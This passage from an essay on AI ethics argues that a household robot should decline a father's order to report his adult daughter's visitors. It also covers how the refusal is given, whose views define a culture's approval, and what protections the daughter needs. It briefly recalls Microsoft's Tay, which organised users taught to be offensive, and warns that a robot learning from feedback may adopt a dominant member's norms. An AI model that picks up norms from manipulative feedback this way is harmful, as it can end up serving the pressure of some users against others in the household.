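A more serious weakness in the case for obeying is that people who approve of a father asking about visitors have not necessarily approved of a machine that watches for them. An aunt who watches the front door sometimes falls asleep, and she may choose not to mention what she saw. Many strict customs are bearable because the people who enforce them make exceptions. A robot that reported every visit would make the custom stricter, so obeying the father would change local practice. Gabriel cites the philosopher Henry Shue's view that human rights protect people against standard threats,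 which can change over time. Constant observation by a household machine could become such a threat.

It is also a poor excuse that the father might do the same thing with a camera. A company is not obliged to sell him a better tool for it, and a robot, unlike a camera, can follow a guest into the kitchen and ask her name.

On balance, the robot should refuse. The limit can be as narrow as not reporting on one capable adult's private life to another member of the household. The robot could still warn everyone about a break-in or call for help in an emergency. Local rules would determine whether it announces guests aloud, whom it greets first, and whether it reminds everyone of a house rule against visitors after ten. The father can still ask his daughter who came.

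If the daughter could waive the limit, her father could press her to do so, and she may depend on him for a place to live. If she agreed and later changed her mind, the messages would stop and he would know why. If nobody in the house can switch the limit off, pressing her would achieve nothing. This is a disadvantage for a daughter who does want her father to know, perhaps because a former boyfriend is harassing her, but she could still tell him herself or ask the robot to send a particular message for her.

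How the robot refuses also matters. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes that a chatbot mark the limits of any view it expresses, point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position for reasons rather than because of power. A robot that did this could tell the father that his daughter may see things differently and listen to a new reason, such as a threat to her safety, but not give way just because he repeats the order or paid for the machine. It should also give the same refusal whether or not anyone has visited, because refusing only on days when she had a guest would reveal the visit.

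### Who speaks for a culture

Whether "many people there would approve" depends on who is asked. If 80% of men and 40% of women in the father's city approve of such reports, and the two groups are equal in size, then 60% of the city approves, although most women do not. Among adult daughters living with their parents, approval might be 20%. A rule based on the whole city's view would then allow the reports, while one based on the views of women or of these daughters would forbid them.

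*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers should state whose judgements define success, whether those of the whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. For a rule about reporting on adult daughters, the judgements of adult daughters should count most, because they bear the consequences. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that developers need to know the context to recognise imbalances of power, and should report the circumstances of the people who label their data. A dataset that recorded only nationality would hide the disagreement between fathers and daughters.

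The people who usually speak for a community have limited authority here. A government can say what its law requires, but not what every family believes. Religious leaders know their tradition well, but they may have a stake in how strictly families keep it. A local distributor wants to sell robots, and the buyers are people like the father. Outside experts are not a safe alternative either. *Culture in the Code* acknowledges that anthropologists imposed their own categories on the communities they studied and mistook one culture's logic for a universal one. A manufacturer could consult all of these groups, but it should ask the people affected by a rule separately and in private, and publish how their answers differed.

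A member who disagrees with the local rules may have few options. In the system that Leibo and colleagues imagine, people can leave for a community whose AI suits them better, although the researchers acknowledge that close ties could make leaving too hard. The daughter cannot choose a different robot for her father's house, so she would have to leave home to get away from it. Leibo and colleagues also argue that a society can function despite deep disagreement if those who lose out see the system as legitimate or cannot escape it. The second condition should worry a robot's designers, because a household can be stable whether the daughter accepts its rules or just can't afford the rent elsewhere, and a robot cannot tell which from the absence of open conflict.

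Learning from approval and disapproval could make this worse. Leibo and colleagues suggest that AI learn a community's norms from such signals, but warn that organised users can abuse the process, as happened in 2016 when a group taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be offensive. In a family, the process can go wrong without organised abuse. If the father scolds the robot freely and his daughter keeps quiet in front of him, the robot will learn his norms and record them as the household's.

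She therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on winning an argument at home. She should be able to read every rule that concerns her, keep the robot out of her own room, and complain to someone outside the family. Designers would have to build these options for the people who live with the robot as well as for its owner, because she can't use a complaint form in the robot's app if her father has the only account.
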